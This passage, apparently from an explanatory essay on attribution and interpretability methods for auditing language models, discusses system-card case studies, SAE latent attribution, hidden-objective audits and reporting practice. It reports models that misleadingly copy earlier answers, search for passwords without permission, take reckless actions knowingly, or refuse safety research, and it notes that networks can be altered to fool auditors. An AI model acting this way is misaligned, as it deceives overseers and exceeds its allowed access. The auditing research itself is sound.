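The graph therefore gave a reason for that particular token, which the list of active features had not. It didn't settle whether the model was being honest. Deception features became active *after* the model had written 491. An activation oracle, a model trained to describe another model's activations in words, also associated the answer with deception. Anthropic concluded that the model had copied its own earlier answer and then recognized that its report was misleading. The section doesn't report an intervention on the earlier calculation,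 which would have tested the graph's explanation directly.

In the card's next four case studies, on topics such as unexpected changes of language and refusals to help with safety research, Anthropic used features and activation oracles instead of attribution graphs. Anthropic's April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview seems to continue this pattern. *Section 4b*, an outside summary of the card's chapter on the model's internals, describes features, steering (adding or removing a feature's direction while the model runs) and written descriptions of activations. It doesn't mention attribution graphs.

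That summary includes an example of why identifying a component's role requires an intervention. A feature for "unsafe or risky code" was linked to episodes in which the model searched for passwords it had no permission to use. Strongly amplifying the feature nearly stopped the searches, although the link suggested it would increase them. The model refused instead, apparently because the feature also represents such code as bad.

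OpenAI has published the most direct comparison between attribution and another tool. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, studied a model that OpenAI had fine-tuned to give inaccurate health information and that then misbehaved more broadly. They wanted to know which of about two million sparse autoencoder features were responsible. An earlier method chose the features whose activity differed most between this model and a well-behaved one. The new method estimated how much each feature had contributed to a bad answer:

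contribution ≈ −(g · d) × ((a − ā) · d)

Here d is the feature's direction, a is the activation, ā is the average activation over many prompts, and g is the gradient of the loss. The loss is low when the model assigns the answer a high probability. This is attribution patching with the average activation as the replacement. The researchers calculated it for 35 pairs of good and bad answers to the same prompts and took the 100 features with the largest differences. They then steered the models with each feature and used another model to grade the results.

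More of the features chosen by attribution than by activity could push a model toward or away from misbehavior. The same was true in a second experiment, which used 148 pairs of answers to study a model that wrongly validated users' beliefs. The same feature, for provocative language, ranked first in both experiments, and amplifying it increased both kinds of misbehavior. In these experiments, attribution produced a better shortlist of features and required only one model, while the older method required two.

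But this success came from using the true gradient. Dupre la Tour and Mossing mention LRP as a possible refinement where the gradient is misleading, and they did not try it. Steering also shows only that a feature *can* produce a behavior, not that it produced the bad answers in the original model.

Exercises with planted flaws would be a better test, because auditors' conclusions can be checked against a known answer. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a concealed goal and asked four teams to investigate it. Three teams found the goal, using sparse autoencoder features, behavioral tests and searches of the training data. The result doesn't show whether LRP would have helped, and there seems to be no such published exercise comparing teams with and without it.

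Attribution can't establish some of the claims made in system cards. For example, Anthropic writes in its June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5 that interpretability analyses indicate the model is aware that some of its reckless actions are transgressive while it takes them. A score for how much a feature contributed to an action could show whether the feature had any role, but not whether the model was aware the action was transgressive.

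### Larger models, longer runs and closed weights

Most of the evidence for these rules comes from models with up to about 8 billion parameters. Exceptions include Mixtral and the Anthropic models used for circuit tracing, but nobody has published a removal test of AttnLRP or CP-LRP on a leading commercial model. RelP's weak results on Qwen2-7B are a reason not to assume that small models are representative.

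Whether attribution scores stay faithful is a bigger concern than the computing power they require. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, the backward pass used to build graphs took 2.4 seconds on a prompt of about 1,500 tokens for the smallest Qwen3 model and 13.3 seconds for the 8-billion-parameter one, on a single GPU.

Long runs raise a different problem, because an agent may write thousands of tokens before the action an auditor wants to explain, and each token depends on the ones before it. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, point out that the usual approach credits the prompt only for its direct influence on the final output and ignores its influence through the text the model generated in between.

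Suppose a plan that the model wrote depends 90% on instruction A and 10% on instruction B, and a later action depends 80% on the plan and 20% directly on B. Of the two instructions, only B gets a direct score. Passing the plan's influence back to the prompt reverses the ranking, giving A 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% and B 20% + 8% = 28%.

Walker and Ewetz do this calculation for every generated token at once, on top of any existing attribution method. Their method improved faithfulness by up to 40% on average in Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. To keep the calculation stable, they discard negative scores, so an instruction that suppressed an action gets no score for doing so. Errors in the underlying scores also carry over from step to step. A backward pass can't cross a tool call, so if an agent searches the web and acts on what it finds, attribution can trace the action to the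 search results but not to the reason for the search, unless that step is attributed separately.

The study by Im and colleagues suggests that the missing influence can be hard to spot by reading, too. A user's suggestion lowered Gemma's accuracy on ethical judgments from 76.2% to 72.6%, but the researchers found explicit mentions of it in only 4 of 500 responses. Many of the highest attribution scores fell on indentation, line breaks and punctuation, so a reader might wrongly dismiss them as noise.

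For most commercial models, outsiders can't run an attribution. *Behold Mythos!*, an article about the release of Claude Mythos 5, lists the model's parameter count, architecture and training methods as undisclosed. Outsiders can't propagate relevance through a model without its weights, and they need to know the architecture to tell whether it has gates or expert routers that need a rule.

An outside auditor can still test whether a token had influence, and put a limit on how often a factor changes decisions, by deleting or replacing text in a prompt and comparing the outputs. Claims about components have to come from the developer or from someone with the developer's permission. In the September 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that it ran most of the evaluations itself and also gave external evaluators access to different versions of the model.

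### Manipulated explanations

Everything so far assumes that nobody is trying to mislead the auditor. Researchers have shown for several attribution methods that someone can modify a network so that its explanations look harmless while its behavior stays almost the same. LRP offers no guarantee against this because its scores depend partly on how a network is written, not only on what it computes.

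The best protection against a misleading explanation is to test the model's behavior directly. An auditor who chooses the replacement texts independently and runs them on the deployed model depends much less on the honesty of whoever supplied the explanation. If the developer supplies the attributions, the auditor should at least be able to reproduce some of them on prompts the developer didn't choose.

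### What regulation asks for

Current rules leave the choice of explanation method open. The EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that rely on high-risk AI systems, such as those that assess creditworthiness. The explanation must cover the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. The Act doesn't require a heatmap or set a faithfulness test for one.

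That freedom is risky for anyone who answers such a request with attribution scores. In the loan example, a frozen rule would have listed the missed payment as the main element and left out the nationality.

Rules for the most capable models focus instead on how a developer manages danger from a model as a whole. Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.1 lists California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice among the regimes its compliance framework addresses. It describes that framework as a set of procedures for assessing and reducing systemic risks. These regimes don't seem to require an explanation of any single output. Attribution could be part of the evidence in a risk assessment, but a developer can apparently comply without it.

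Outside reviewers have begun to examine system cards. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compares that card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google on transparency, verifiability and reporting practice. If a card showed an attribution as a picture without stating the rule or baseline, the attribution would be hard to verify.

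### What to report with an attribution

An audit report should first specify which output token the scores explain and which alternative it is compared with. "Why did the model refuse?" is too vague because the answer depends on both. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, changing the contrast token in 12 cases replaced an average of about 2.5 of the top 10 tokens.

The names "LRP" and "RelP" don't specify the rule for each kind of operation precisely enough, so the report should also state what the method does with attention weights, the softmax, gates, routers and normalization scales, and what baseline it compares activations with. It should also list any tokens that the auditor left out. Many studies omit the marker at the start of the text because it receives so much relevance, but in one of the MATH failures that marker was the main source of support for the wrong answer.

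The auditor should then run at least one rule that freezes attention and one that doesn't. If a token scores well only when relevance passes through the attention weights, it may be acting by directing attention, which is worth investigating. Agreement between the rules is reassuring but isn't independent confirmation, because CP-LRP and AttnLRP both freeze the normalization scale and both assign almost no relevance to the query when a head is saturated.

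Finally, every claim needs a matching intervention, a control, and a reported effect size. For a claim about a token, the auditor should replace the token with the alternative the claim is about, and do the same to a few low-scoring tokens as a control. For a claim about a component, the auditor should change the whole proposed group, then a random group of the same size as a control, using prompts that weren't part of the search. The report should also include failed tests, because readers can't judge three successful interventions without knowing how many the auditor tried.

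For the loan model, an adequate entry might read: "We explained the logit for 'reject' minus the logit for 'approve', using CP-LRP and AttnLRP with a baseline of zero. Neither method ranked nationality among the top ten tokens in most files. We then replaced the nationality, and the details that revealed it, in 300 randomly drawn applications, and the decision changed in 41. Nationality affects this model's decisions, but the attributions did not show it."
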